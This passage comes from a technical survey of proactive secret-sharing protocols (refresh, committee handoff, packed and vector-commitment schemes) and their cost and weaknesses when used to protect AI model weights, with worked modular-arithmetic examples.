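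The basic refresh requires little communication or computation. Each server sends one number to every other server, so n servers send n(n − 1) numbers in total, which is 6 for three servers and 72 for nine. The servers only need to add and multiply modulo q.

The checks cost much more. Each server raises numbers to powers t times for its own commitments, and t + 1 times for each of the n − 1 values it receives, a total of

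t + (n − 1)(t + 1)

exponentiations per secret. This is 5 for three servers with t = 1, and 44 for nine servers with t = 4. Many of these are quick, because exponents such as j and j² are small when there are few servers. The slow ones, with full-length exponents, number t + n − 1, or 3 and 12 in the two cases. If no one makes an accusation, the servers send 2n broadcasts: one with the commitments and encrypted values, and one acceptance from each server. Encryption, signatures and updating the table come on top.

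All this takes a fraction of a second for a signing key. But a company that treated each weight of a seven-billion-parameter model as a separate secret would need 21 billion slow exponentiations on each of its three servers at every refresh.

The commitments also need larger moduli than those used for running neural networks. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, an attacker could find each discrete logarithm in roughly a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. The attacker could then recover the coefficients from Feldman's commitments, or cheat with Pedersen's. To prevent this, the servers would need a modulus of about 256 bits, which would make each share of a weight four times as large.

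### When the check itself leaks

Both kinds of commitment rely on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. Several cryptographers therefore looked for a refresh whose checks hold however much computing power an attacker has. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel showed in *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (2007) that such a refresh is harder to design than it seems.

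In these schemes, the secret is the value f(0, 0) of a symmetric polynomial in two variables, meaning that f(x, y) = f(y, x). Server i holds the one-variable polynomial hᵢ(x) = f(x, i). Servers i and j can check each other by comparing hᵢ(j) with hⱼ(i), which should be equal. Only the values hᵢ(0) are needed to recover the secret, so they serve as ordinary Shamir shares.

Doug Stinson and Ruizhong Wei published a refresh for such a scheme in 1999. Each server adds a random symmetric polynomial z(x, y) with z(0, 0) = 0. To prove that this value is 0, the server broadcasts z(x, 0), and everyone checks it at x = 0. Paolo D'Arco and Stinson later noticed that the broadcast also reveals how much z changes each hᵢ(0), since that amount is z(0, i), which equals z(i, 0) by symmetry.

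Suppose the values hᵢ(0) are 8, 11 and 14, as in the example, and the broadcasts add up to 2x. A thief who stole the 8 before the refresh can listen to the broadcasts and add 2 to get server 1's new value, 10. The thief can keep the stolen value up to date through every later refresh, until a break-in at another server yields enough values to recover the secret.

The attack needs a thief who moves between servers over time, because the scheme is secure against an attacker who stays on the same few servers. The thief doesn't have to be inside any server during the refresh, so counting a server compromised during a refresh as compromised in both epochs doesn't prevent the attack.

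D'Arco and Stinson proposed two repairs, and both had flaws. In the first, the polynomials are no longer symmetric and each server holds two of them. The broadcast still reveals the change to one of the two, which is enough for an attack. In the second, the servers multiply each update by y, so its value at (0, 0) is always 0 and they need no broadcast to prove it. But this makes the shares asymmetric, so each server has to keep a running total of all updates for the checks. A thief who copies a share and its running total can subtract the total from the share to get the server's original share. By doing this to enough servers, however far apart in time, the thief can collect enough original shares to recover the secret.

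The repair that Nikov and colleagues give is to multiply the update by x + y:

new f(x, y) = f(x, y) + (x + y) × z(x, y).

The factor x + y is 0 at (0, 0), so the secret can't change, whatever z is. The factor is also symmetric, so the servers don't need a running total. But z's degree must now be one lower than f's, so a smaller group of servers can work out z together. If f has degree d, recovering the secret still takes d + 1 shares, but the scheme can withstand only d − 1 compromised servers in an epoch. Tolerating one cheating server then takes five servers. Four are enough if the attacker never moves, and three with commitments.

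Nikov and colleagues also studied resharing, which builds the new shares from subshares of the old ones. In the simplest version for two-variable polynomials, the new value hᵢ(0) equals the old one, so the refresh gives no protection. A second version randomises these values, but each server has to broadcast a polynomial to prove that it shared the right number, and a thief can use those broadcasts to update a stolen share. Nikov and colleagues knew of no fix for resharing in this setting and left open whether one exists.

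The checks cause all these leaks except the one in the simplest resharing. The basic refresh of 1995 has no checks, and it is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power if the links are private and every server follows the protocol. The versions with commitments are also safe from these attacks, as long as nobody can break the commitments. A company with three servers therefore has to choose between trusting its servers to send correct values and trusting a mathematical assumption.

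### The same refresh in 2026

*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) presents a scheme for sharing signing keys of the post-quantum standard ML-DSA. It describes the refresh in three steps that match the basic 1995 version. Each server shares the number 0, sends out the pieces, and adds the pieces it receives to its current share.

Pivot specifies the refresh in more detail. Its servers share a key that they use to compute a function of a client's input without seeing the input. They commit to the coefficients of their zero polynomials much as in the 1995 scheme, but Pivot allows any commitments that can be added together, including types designed to withstand quantum computers. No server publishes a commitment to a constant term, so the commitment to the key stays the same from one epoch to the next. Anyone can check that the refresh hasn't changed the key by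 comparing the commitments from before and after. A complaint contains the disputed value with the sender's signature, so outsiders can judge it too.

Pivot also adds a rule for switching from old shares to new ones. The servers need one because a calculation that mixes the two gives a wrong result, as with the 8 and the 15 above. The switch has four stages:

1. A leader, whose role passes to another server each epoch, proposes a certificate. It contains the new epoch number, the new commitments and the list of servers whose zero polynomials count.
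2. Each server compares the certificate with its own results and, if they agree, broadcasts a signed message that it is prepared to switch.
3. Once a server has t + 1 such messages for the same certificate, it broadcasts a signed commitment to switch.
4. Once it has t + 1 of those, it starts to use its new share and erases the old one.

Until the last stage, every server keeps answering with its old share. Erasing it earlier could destroy the key if the switch failed.

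Each client request specifies the epoch and its certificate, and a server in a different epoch refuses the request. A request that arrives during a switch between epochs may therefore fail, and the client then has to repeat it. The Pivot paper notes that on a slow network the servers may not all switch at the same moment, and that uninterrupted service would need an addition such as a grace period.

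A language model running on shares would often be partway through an answer when a refresh is due. At the speed of PUMA, the three-server system described earlier, an answer of 100 tokens takes more than five hours. The servers could switch to the new shares before finishing the answer, because the old and new shares stand for the same weights and the intermediate results have their own shares. The servers would only have to agree on the multiplication at which they all switch.

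Pivot's security proof covers attackers who read the memory of compromised servers but don't make them break the protocol. An intruder who does make them break it could exploit the switch to new shares. Up to t of the t + 1 messages may come from compromised servers, so a single honest server may switch and erase its old share before the other honest servers have received any messages. Suppose an intruder controls server 1, server 2 has already moved to its new share, 15, and server 3 still has its old share, 14. These shares lie on different lines, so if server 1 doesn't help, the honest servers can't recover the secret until server 3 receives the missing messages. Pivot avoids this by assuming a broadcast channel that delivers every message to all honest servers, though messages on the internet can arrive late or not at all. Herzberg and colleagues also assumed such a channel in 1995, along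 with a clock shared by all the servers.

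## 1997 to 2008: passing shares to new servers over unreliable networks

The 1995 protocol also assumes that the same servers hold the shares for as long as the secret matters. A company that serves a model for three years can't rely on that. Hardware wears out, contracts with cloud providers end, and the company may want to drop a server that intruders keep getting into.

Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, describe an intruder who has permanently taken over two servers and is about to take over two more. The other servers can leave the first two out of the next refresh, but they can't prepare for the next two losses without new members or a different threshold. Schultz (2007), in *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing*, argues that even a cleaned server counts as a new one, because the other servers identify it only by its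 keys, which have to change. Schultz also recommends replacing servers that show no sign of a fault, since an intruder can keep a compromised server behaving normally while breaking into others. The threshold t may also need to change, since a newly discovered flaw in Windows might justify raising it until Microsoft fixes the flaw.

The basic refresh can't bring in a new server, because it adds an update value to each old share and a new server has no share to add it to. To bring one in, the servers need a handoff, which moves the secret from one committee (the servers that hold the shares in a given epoch) to another.

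### Splitting each share again

In Desmedt and Jajodia's method, each old server treats its own share as a secret and splits it among the new servers. This is called resharing, and the pieces are called subshares.

Let t be the old threshold and t′ the new one. When t + 1 old servers recover the secret s, they multiply each share sᵢ by its public weight λᵢ, also called a Lagrange coefficient. To reshare the secret instead, they do the following:

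1. Old server i draws a random polynomial uᵢ(x) of degree t′ with uᵢ(0) = sᵢ, and sends the subshare uᵢ(j) to each new server j over a private link.
2. New server j multiplies each subshare by the sender's Lagrange coefficient and adds the results. The sum is its new share.
3. The old servers erase their shares and subshares.

The new shares all lie on the polynomial U(x) = Σ λᵢuᵢ(x). Its degree is at most t′, and its value at x = 0 is Σ λᵢsᵢ, which is s. The new servers in effect carry out the recovery on subshares, so the secret never appears on any machine.

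Suppose the company wants to move from three servers, any two of which can recover the secret, to five servers, any three of which can. The old shares lie on the line 5 + 5x modulo 17 from the last section. Old servers 1 and 2 hold the shares 10 and 15, and their Lagrange coefficients are 2 and −1. Server 1 splits its share with the polynomial 10 + x + 2x², and server 2 uses 15 + 3x + x².

| New server | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
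|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subshare from old server 1 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Subshare from old server 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| New share (2 × first − second) | 7 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 7 |

The combined polynomial is 2(10 + x + 2x²) − (15 + 3x + x²), which equals 5 + 16x + 3x² modulo 17. New servers 1, 2 and 3 therefore hold the shares 7, 15 and 12. Their Lagrange coefficients are 3, −3 and 1, so they can recover the secret as 21 − 45 + 12 = −12, which equals 5 modulo 17.

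A thief who has one old share and two new ones still learns nothing about the secret. The shares give three equations in four unknowns: the secret, the slope of the old line and two coefficients of the new polynomial. For every possible secret, exactly one choice of the other three unknowns fits the shares. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* (Wong, Wang and Wing, 2002) proves the general case with t old shares and t′ new ones.

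Stolen subshares don't change this, because at least one of the t + 1 old servers is honest, and the thief sees at most t′ subshares of that server's share, which reveal nothing about the share.

Desmedt and Jajodia prove that resharing works for a wide class of schemes, including ones that work modulo 2⁶⁴, as most systems for running language models on shares do. With additive sharing, all the coefficients are 1. Each old server splits its number into random parts that add up to it, and each new server sums the parts it receives.

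### A server that splits the wrong number

An old server can change the secret by splitting the wrong number. Suppose an intruder controls old server 2 and makes it split 16 instead of 15, using 16 + 3x + x². Every subshare it sends is then 1 too high. Server 2's coefficient is −1, so every new share is 1 too low: 6, 14, 11, 14 and 6. The new shares are consistent with one another, but the secret recovered from them is 4 instead of 5.

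Feldman's check from the last section doesn't catch this, because it only proves that the subshares lie on one polynomial of the right degree, which they do. Wong and Wing (2001), in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution*, showed that the new servers need this check but must also confirm that each old server split its real share.

Wong and colleagues added the missing check. Each old server i publishes g^(sᵢ), a commitment to the number it has split, and the old servers also send the new ones g^s. The new servers then check that

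g^s = the product of the values (g^(sᵢ))^(λᵢ) (mod p).

With p = 103 and g = 8, as before, the secret s = 5 gives g^s = 14 modulo 103. Server 1 publishes 8¹⁰ = 93 and server 2 publishes 8¹⁵ = 66. The new servers calculate 93² ÷ 66 = 14 and accept. If server 2 splits 16 instead of its share, 15, it has to publish 8¹⁶ = 13, or its subshares will fail Feldman's check. The new servers then get 93² ÷ 13 = 79 instead of 14 and detect the error.

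However, the new servers can't tell which old server sent false data. Both the commitments and g^s come from the old servers, and server 2 could send 79 as its version of g^s. The new servers would see that the two old servers' values differ, but they have no record of their own to check them against. In Wong and colleagues' protocol, the new servers start again with a different group of t + 1 old servers until everything matches. Every such group includes at least one honest server, so a false value of g^s will always conflict with an honest server's value.

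In the worst case, the new servers try every group that includes a liar before they find one that doesn't. With t liars among n old servers, the number of failed attempts is

C(n, t + 1) − C(n − t, t + 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is 2 for three servers with t = 1, 125 for nine with t = 4, and 352,715 for 21 with t = 10. The new servers could avoid most of these attempts by asking all the old servers for g^s and for the commitments to every share. At most t of them lie, so any version that t + 1 of them send must be correct.

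The protocol also requires every new server to be honest. If a single one broadcasts "abort", the handoff fails, so an intruder in one new server could block every attempt. Schultz calls this requirement unrealistic because the new servers are connected to the same network as the old ones. For model weights, the servers would also need to use Pedersen's commitments instead of g^s, which gives away a secret with few possible values, as described in the last section.

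### When messages can arrive late

The 1995 protocol and the one by Wong and colleagues both rely on a broadcast channel that delivers every message. The internet is closer to an asynchronous network, in which message delays have no upper limit. An attacker can also cause delays by flooding a server's connection, which is much easier than breaking into the server.

On an unreliable network, nobody can tell a slow server from one that has crashed. Schultz points out that if the 1995 protocol sets any time limit for an accused server to defend itself, an honest server could be condemned because its answer is late.

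Tolerating the same number of faults also takes more servers. If t of n servers may never answer, the others can wait for only n − t answers. Another t of those may come from compromised servers, which leaves n − 2t honest answers. Recovering or resharing the secret takes t + 1 honest answers, so n must be at least 3t + 1. With t = 1, the company would need four servers instead of three.

Epochs also become harder to define. Without a shared clock, one server may have moved on to its new share while another still holds an old one, and both may operate as if they were in the current epoch. An epoch can then end only when the servers have erased their old shares, not at a set time. An attacker can therefore lengthen an epoch by holding back the refresh messages. Suppose the company plans a weekly refresh and the attacker blocks it for a month. The servers keep their old shares, so the attacker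 has a month instead of a week to make t + 1 break-ins. The security proof still holds, because it assumes at most t break-ins per epoch however long the epoch lasts, but that assumption is much less plausible for a month.

If the protocol goes ahead without the blocked server, the attacker can still make use of that server. Schultz describes an "isolation attack", which with four servers and t = 1 works like this:

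1. The intruder breaks into server 1, copies its share and cuts server 4 off from the network.
2. The other three servers complete a handoff. Servers 2 and 3 erase their old shares, but server 4 still has its own.
3. The intruder breaks into server 2, which no longer holds an old share.
4. The intruder reconnects server 4. Servers 1 and 2 act as if the old epoch had never ended and start the handoff again. The intruder controls two of the three participants and can arrange to know all the random values that should hide server 4's share.
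5. Server 4 follows the protocol and sends out its masked share. The intruder removes the mask and combines the result with the share from server 1.

The intruder never broke into server 4, and entered server 2 only after that server had erased its old share. Schultz prevents the attack with forward-secure signatures. At the end of each epoch, a server changes its signing key in a way that can't be reversed, so nobody can use the new key to sign messages for an earlier epoch. The intruder in server 2 then can't produce a message that server 4 would accept. The encryption keys have to change in the same way, or an intruder could decrypt messages recorded before the break-in.

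*APSS*, described below, rules the attack out by definition. Its epoch ends only when the last honest server has erased its old share, so the break-in at server 2 is the second in the same epoch and exceeds the limit. But an operator has little reason to expect an attacker who is delaying one server to stay within that limit. Schultz's definition is safer because break-ins at a server stop counting toward the limit once that server has erased its share.

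### Three ways to agree

As in the 1995 refresh, all the servers must use the same contributions, or their shares will be inconsistent. No deterministic protocol can guarantee that servers on an asynchronous network will reach agreement, even if only one of them may crash. The three protocols below avoid this problem in different ways, and all tolerate t faults among 3t + 1 servers.

In *Asynchronous Verifiable Secret Sharing and Proactive Cryptosystems* (Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues, 2002), every server reshares its share, and the servers vote on which resharings to combine. The voting protocol relies on jointly tossed coins, which an attacker who controls the network can't predict, so the vote eventually ends. The shares come from polynomials in two variables, so any two servers' shares have a point in common. A server that missed its share can rebuild it from the points it has in common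 with t + 1 others. The committee has to stay the same, and Schultz estimates that the data each server sends grows as t⁴.

In *APSS* (2005), Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse tried to do without a vote. The servers run t + 1 refreshes in parallel, each directed by a different coordinator, so at least one coordinator is honest. This may produce several new sets of shares, any of which can be used. Schultz notes that the servers still need something much like a vote to decide when they can safely delete the old shares.

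APSS builds its shares from splits in which every part is needed to recover the secret. Schultz describes a separate split for each possible group of t + 1 servers. Each server belongs to C(3t, t) of these groups and stores one value for each, as large as the secret. That makes 3 values per server for four servers with t = 1, 84 for ten servers with t = 3, and 18,564 for nineteen servers with t = 6. In one implementation that Schultz cites, a single refresh sent 47 kB in total for t = 1, 3.4 MB for t = 2 and 220 MB for t = 3. Schultz also cites an estimate that a reliable system needs a t of at least 6, which would make APSS impractical. A company with four servers could manage the storage, since three values per server is only one more than in replicated sharing on three servers, but it couldn't add many more servers.

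*Mobile proactive secret sharing*, a conference paper by Schultz, Barbara Liskov and Moses Liskov (2008), presented the third protocol. The protocol can transfer the secret to an entirely different committee with a different threshold. A coordinator collects the servers' contributions and proposes which ones to use, and the other servers replace the coordinator if it misbehaves or takes too long. Delays never cause the protocol to reveal or corrupt the secret, but it is guaranteed to finish only if delays don't keep growing exponentially.

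### Handing over masked shares

The mobile scheme combines the two techniques of 1995, refresh and share recovery, in one step, without splitting the old shares. The old servers don't simply refresh their shares and pass them on to new servers, because each old server would then know a new share. With t = 1, an intruder in one old server and one new server could hold two new shares, which is enough to recover the secret.

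The old servers add a second random polynomial for each new server. Let P(x) be the old polynomial. The servers jointly create a polynomial Q(x) that is zero at x = 0, as in a refresh. For the new server with number k, they also create a polynomial Rₖ(x) that is zero at x = k, as in share recovery. Old server i sends new server k the value P(i) + Q(i) + Rₖ(i). From t + 1 such values, the new server works out the polynomial P + Q + Rₖ and evaluates it at k. Rₖ is zero there, so the result is P(k) + Q(k), its refreshed share of the secret.

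Suppose four old servers, numbered 1 to 4, hold shares on the line 5 + 5x, with arithmetic modulo 17. They create Q(x) = 3x, which makes the new line 5 + 8x. For new server 5, they create R₅(x) = 2(x − 5). Old server 1 adds 3 and −8 to its share of 10 and sends 5. Old server 2 adds 6 and −6 to its share of 15 and sends 15. New server 5 computes the line through these two points, 12 + 10x. At x = 5 this line equals 62, which is 11 modulo 17. The new line has the same value there, since 5 + 40 = 45 is also 11 modulo 17. At x = 0, the line server 5 computes equals 12 instead of the secret, 5, so it reveals nothing about the secret.

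The new servers need numbers that no old server has used. If an old server were also number 5, its value of R₅ would be zero, and it could work out the share of the new server 5.

No single server must know Q or Rₖ, so every old server proposes random polynomials, along with commitments to them. The servers agree on a set of valid proposals and add them up. The scheme tolerates up to t compromised servers in the old committee and another t in the new one during the handoff, whereas Wong and colleagues allow none in the new one.

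The data each server sends grows as t³ when few servers are faulty, but as t⁴ when t servers are faulty, because the coordinator may have to forward many proposals in full. An attacker who can compromise each coordinator in turn can also force up to t restarts. Schultz presents this as the first practical scheme for changing committees, since earlier ones could need exponential communication.

But the scheme was designed for keys. Even with t = 1, each old server sends every other old server a proposal containing 20 values per secret, plus commitments. In the 1997 resharing, an old server sends each new server only one number per secret. The difference is trivial for a single key, but with a trillion weights at 64 bits each, one proposal would take up 160 TB, not counting the commitments.

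### Old servers that keep their shares

None of these protocols can make the old shares useless, so raising the threshold at a handoff protects only the new shares. In the example with five new servers, recovering the secret takes any three of the new shares. But old servers 1 and 2 can still recover it by themselves if they have kept their old shares, 10 and 15.

Desmedt and Jajodia calculate that at least n − t of the old servers must erase their shares, which leaves at most t old shares. That is two of three servers when t = 1, and five of nine when t = 4. Security therefore depends on no attacker compromising t + 1 old servers before they erase their shares. A server whose cloud provider keeps a copy of its share also counts as compromised, even if nobody broke in.

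The same condition applies to a refresh within a fixed committee, but it is harder to meet in a handoff. The company still runs its software on the servers that stay in the committee and can check their disks later, but a server that leaves may go back to a provider who rents it to someone else, or to a dealer who resells its parts. The company may also be replacing a provider because it no longer trusts that provider to follow instructions.

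Suppose the company finds an intruder in old server 3, whose share is 3, and moves the weights to a new committee. The intruder still has that share and needs only one of the other two old shares, 10 or 15, to recover the weights. The handoff therefore protects the weights only once servers 1 and 2 have both erased their shares, and until then the company has to guard those two servers as closely as the new ones. But the old servers have to keep their shares until enough new servers have confirmed that they hold valid ones, and on an asynchronous network an attacker can delay those confirmations.

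Every handoff also leaves behind another set of old shares that could be enough to recover the weights. If each of three servers independently failed to erase its share one time in a hundred, two or more would fail in about one handoff in 3,400. But real failures are unlikely to be independent. If all three servers run the same deletion program, a single bug that makes it miss a temporary file can leave all three shares behind.

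## 2005 to 2025: refreshing files rather than keys

The refresh and handoff protocols of 1995 to 2008 suit keys, which take up a few hundred bytes at most. They process each secret separately, so the work they require grows in proportion to the amount of data. Subbiah, Ahamad and Blough warned in *Using Byzantine Quorum Systems to Manage Confidential Data* (2004) that refreshing ordinary files this way would use up much of a storage system's resources and cause considerable downtime.

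Geihs, Schabhüser and Buchmann (2019), in *Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Large Data via Concise Vector Commitments*, calculated how much broadcasting and computation the 1995 protocol needs for a 128 kB file on three servers with t = 1. The protocol divides the file into about 4,000 secrets of 32 bytes. The owner has to broadcast 2 MB of commitments to secret-share the file, and each refresh takes another 15 MB of broadcasts and more than 40,000 exponentiations on every server.

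### One refresh for all stored data

Subbiah and Blough (2005), in *Practical Share Renewal for Large Amounts of Data*, proposed refreshing everything on the servers with a new sharing of a single number. They call this number the system secret, U. The servers create it jointly and none of them knows it. With Shamir shares, the method works like this:

1. To set up the system, each server picks a random number, and U is the sum of these numbers. The servers turn them into Shamir shares of U with Desmedt and Jajodia's resharing. They create shares of −U in the same way.
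2. When an owner stores an object S, the servers make a new sharing of U for that object alone. Each server adds its new share of U to its share of S and deletes the share of U. The servers now hold shares of S + U, and they set a counter R for the object to 1.
3. At each refresh, the servers make one new sharing of U. Each server adds its new share of U to its shares of all the objects and then deletes it. The servers raise every counter by 1, so they now hold shares of S + R × U. They also refresh their shares of U and −U.
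4. When the owner reads S, each server adds R times its share of −U to its share of the object and sends the result. These results are shares of S.

The servers run the 1995 refresh only three times per epoch (for U, for −U and for the new sharing), however many objects they store. Nine servers with a million objects would exchange 216 numbers instead of 72 million. Each server must still add a number to every share it holds, but this takes no communication. Storing an object takes one extra run of the refresh, and reading it takes one extra multiplication and one addition per server. Subbiah and Blough consider only attackers who read data, not ones who make servers break the protocol.

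### Why one increment is not enough

The method saves so much because each server adds the same number to all its shares. This also makes it insecure against an attack that Subbiah and Blough don't consider. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be server i's shares of two objects, A and B, and let uᵢ be the number it adds at the refresh. The new shares are aᵢ + uᵢ and bᵢ + uᵢ, so their difference is still aᵢ − bᵢ, and later refreshes don't change it either.

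These differences are Shamir shares. If the owner stored A and B in the same epoch, their shares both contain the same multiple of U, which cancels out, so the differences are shares of A − B. A thief can collect them from t + 1 servers over several epochs, without controlling more than t servers in any one epoch, and then calculate A − B.

Suppose the system secret is 4 and the two objects are the weights 5 and 9, with all arithmetic modulo 17. The servers store the weights as 9 and 13, on the lines 9 + 2x and 13 + 7x. At the refresh, they add 4 + 6x to both lines.

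| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share of first weight | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Old share of second weight | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Difference | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| Number added to both | 10 | 16 | 5 |
| New share of first weight | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| New share of second weight | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Difference | 8 | 3 | 15 |

In March, before the refresh, the thief copies 11 and 3 from server 1 and notes the difference, 8. The following January, the thief copies 12 and 9 from server 2 and gets a difference of 3. The usual recovery gives 2 × 8 − 3 = 13, which is −4 modulo 17, the same as the difference between the secrets, 5 − 9.

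An attacker who knows B can add it to A − B and get A. This contradicts Subbiah and Blough's Theorem 2, that an attacker who can read some objects can't recover any other. Their proof starts from the fact that the servers mask each object with its own sharing of U when they store it, so the shares of different objects are unrelated at first. They then argue that the attacker can't learn the numbers added at later refreshes, and so can't combine shares of A from different epochs. But the attacker doesn't need those numbers, because subtracting one object's share from the other's removes them.

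The system secret, U, isn't safe either. If a client stores one object, B, before a refresh and another, C, after it, the servers then hold shares of B + 2U and C + U. The differences between these shares give B − C + U. The client knows B and C, so it can work out U, which contradicts Theorem 1. Subbiah and Blough show that a client who knows U can recover other people's objects. They advise changing the system secret occasionally, but this also adds the same number to all objects stored in the same epoch, so the differences between those objects stay the same.

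For a model, the thief learns almost everything. The owner shares all the weights at the start, so the thief learns the difference between each weight and the first, and lacks only the first weight. If that weight is a 16-bit number, the thief can try every possible value and run the resulting model each time.

To prevent the attack, the servers would have to change each weight's shares by a different random amount, which is the work the method avoids. The abstract of Subbiah's 2007 dissertation, *Efficient Proactive Security for Sensitive Data Storage*, describes a different technique, GridSharing, and mentions neither the system secret nor a repair. GridSharing combines additive sharing of single bits with replication, and Subbiah reports that it could protect several hundred gigabytes in experiments.

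### Several secrets in one polynomial

Packed sharing reduces the number of shares instead. The owner hides several secrets in one polynomial, each at a different point, and every server still holds just one value. Matthew Franklin and Moti Yung introduced the technique in 1992, and *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited* (Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, 2013) presented the first way to refresh its shares.

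For example, the owner can hide the weights 5 and 9 in the polynomial 5 + 3x + 7x² modulo 17, which equals 5 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 16. Servers 1, 2 and 3 hold its values at x = 1, 2 and 3 as their shares, which are 15, 5 and 9, and other servers hold its values at other points. To refresh both weights at once, the servers add a random polynomial that is zero at x = 0 and x = 16, such as 2x(x + 1). The first three shares become 2, 0 and 16, but the new polynomial, 5 + 5x + 9x², still equals 5 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 16.

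A polynomial that carries b secrets and hides them from t servers has degree t + b − 1. Any t shares reveal nothing about the secrets, and recovering all of them takes t + b shares. Any number of shares in between reveals partial information about them. The rule that a share can't be smaller than the secret holds only when t + 1 shares reveal everything, so packing can make each share smaller than the combined secrets.

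In the example, t is 1, and the shares of servers 1 and 2 together narrow the 289 possible pairs of weights to 17. Real weights are at greater risk because they use only a small part of the modulus's range. Two 16-bit weights have about four billion possible pairs, and with a 61-bit modulus, perhaps only one fits the two shares. An operator should therefore assume that t + 1 shares are enough to steal packed weights.

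The refresh takes little work for two reasons. One polynomial refreshes b secrets, and the servers get more polynomials from the same random numbers. In the 1995 protocol, n servers each contribute a random zero polynomial, and the contributions are added to make a single one. But a thief who controls t servers knows only t of the contributions, so the other n − t contain enough randomness for n − t separate polynomials. Baron and colleagues extract these with a hyper-invertible matrix, a table of numbers in which every square block left after deleting rows and columns has an inverse. Multiplying the contributions by this matrix mixes them so that the n − t extracted polynomials look random to the thief.

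With n = 32 servers, t = 4 and b = 8, the servers send 992 numbers to exchange one contribution each. They can get 28 polynomials from these, enough to refresh 224 secrets, so each secret takes between four and five numbers, not counting the checks. The 1995 refresh would take 992 numbers per secret. As n grows, t and b can grow with it, and the amount sent per secret stays constant.

The checks use the same kind of matrix. When a server has to restore a lost share, the others first secret-share their own shares among themselves. Each server then checks one random mixture of the results, which reveals nothing about the secrets. If it finds an error, it accuses the sender, and the group stops trusting both the accuser and the sender. This is much simpler than the 1995 procedure for settling accusations, but each cheating server can make the group stop trusting an honest one too. Baron and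 colleagues calculate that this lowers the fraction of compromised servers the scheme tolerates from a quarter to an eighth.

A company would therefore need eight servers to withstand one break-in per epoch. Baron and colleagues can raise the limit to almost a third, or almost half if they accept a tiny chance of failure, by having a committee of servers do the work of each server in the protocol. An attacker then has to take over much of a committee to control one participant. This multiplies the work per secret by a constant, but Geihs and colleagues consider the overhead high in practice. They also point out that the method can't pack anything on three servers with t = 1, since the batch size they give for it, n − 3t, is then zero.

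Baron and colleagues designed the 2013 scheme for joint computation, and its servers refresh their shares after every layer of the calculation. They warn that a mobile adversary can also collect random numbers prepared in advance unless the servers refresh those too, so their servers prepare such numbers only shortly before use. Language-model systems that use prepared random triples would have the same problem. Packing also makes the calculation harder, because the servers can add or multiply two packs only position by position and have to rearrange them between layers.

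Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues (2015), in *Communication-Optimal Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups*, extended the scheme to handoffs, with large data files in mind. Schultz's handoff creates a separate masking polynomial for every new server, which takes at least n² numbers for every n secrets. In the 2015 scheme, the old servers share their own shares in packs, along with packs of random numbers and packs of zeros. Each new server gets a combination of these that lets it work out its new share but not the corresponding old one. No old server learns the new shares, and the communication per secret remains constant. The number of servers can at most double or halve in one handoff.

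Bandarupalli, Ji and colleagues (2025) reshared a batch of 100,000 secrets between committees of 112 servers in less than a minute. That is fast for a file, but a model with seven billion parameters would fill 70,000 such batches if each weight were a separate secret.

### When most of the servers are compromised

The packed schemes above assume that most servers are honest. In *Brief Announcement: Proactive Secret Sharing with a Dishonest Majority* (2016), Dolev, Eldefrawy and colleagues presented the first refresh that keeps a secret safe even if an intruder has compromised more than half of the servers. The intruder may read the memory of a majority of the servers but make only a minority of them cheat. With n servers, communication grows as n⁴ for a single secret and as n³ per secret in batches.

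Ordinary packing stores b secrets in one polynomial of degree d but hides them from only d + 1 − b servers, so every extra secret lowers the threshold by one. *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019) reduced this loss by using a polynomial g(x, y) in two variables. The scheme places the secrets on the polynomial's diagonal, where x = y, and gives each server a one-variable polynomial as its share.

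An intruder who holds m of these shares may also learn the matching polynomials in the other direction. This still leaves (d + 1 − m)² numbers in g unknown. The secrets stay hidden as long as at least b numbers are unknown, so the threshold is d + 1 − √b. With 18 servers, d = 16 and b = 16, the secrets are safe from 13 compromised servers. With ordinary packing at the same degree and batch size, they would be safe from only one. The communication also falls to n² per secret at the largest batch size.

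But the higher threshold makes the data easier to lose. With d = n − 2, the servers need n − 1 working shares to restore a lost one, so the protocol can't repair the loss of two servers at once. A cheating majority can also stop the protocol, even if it can't read the secrets. A company with three servers gains nothing, because d is then 1, each polynomial carries one secret, and t is 1, as in Shamir's scheme.

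*Communication-Efficient Proactive MPC for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2022) extended the method to computing on shares. It kept communication at n² per secret, whereas earlier protocols of this kind needed n⁴ and couldn't change their members.

### One commitment for many blocks

For small groups of servers, Geihs and colleagues kept the 1995 refresh and made its checks cheaper. Their scheme uses a vector commitment, which is a single short value that fixes a whole list of numbers. For a list m₁, …, m_L, the commitment is

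C = g₀^r × g₁^(m₁) × … × g_L^(m_L) (mod p),

where r is a random number and the bases g₀, …, g_L are public. With L = 1, this is Pedersen's commitment. A longer list makes C no larger, and the random r still hides all the numbers completely.

Multiplying two such commitments adds the lists they commit to, so the check from the 1995 protocol still works. A server that refreshes 128 blocks draws 128 zero polynomials. With t = 1, each has one coefficient, and the server commits to all 128 coefficients with one value instead of 128. Each receiver checks its 128 values with one equation. A failed check shows that the sender is at fault, but not which value is wrong.

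For the 128 kB file, lists of this length cut the owner's broadcast from 2 MB to 16 kB and the broadcasts for each refresh from 15 MB to 120 kB. By Geihs and colleagues' formula, the private messages each server sends shrink from about 790 kB to 400 kB, because a whole list needs only one extra random number. The traffic is then close to that of a refresh without checks.

Committing to 128 numbers together rather than separately only halves the computation, from 256 exponentiations to 129. Each server must therefore perform more than 20,000 exponentiations to refresh 128 kB, or about five for every 32-byte block. Geihs and colleagues identify this computation as the remaining bottleneck.

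A 32-byte block could hold sixteen 16-bit weights, which would reduce the overhead per weight. But the servers could no longer multiply the weights individually, so this would work only for a model in storage.

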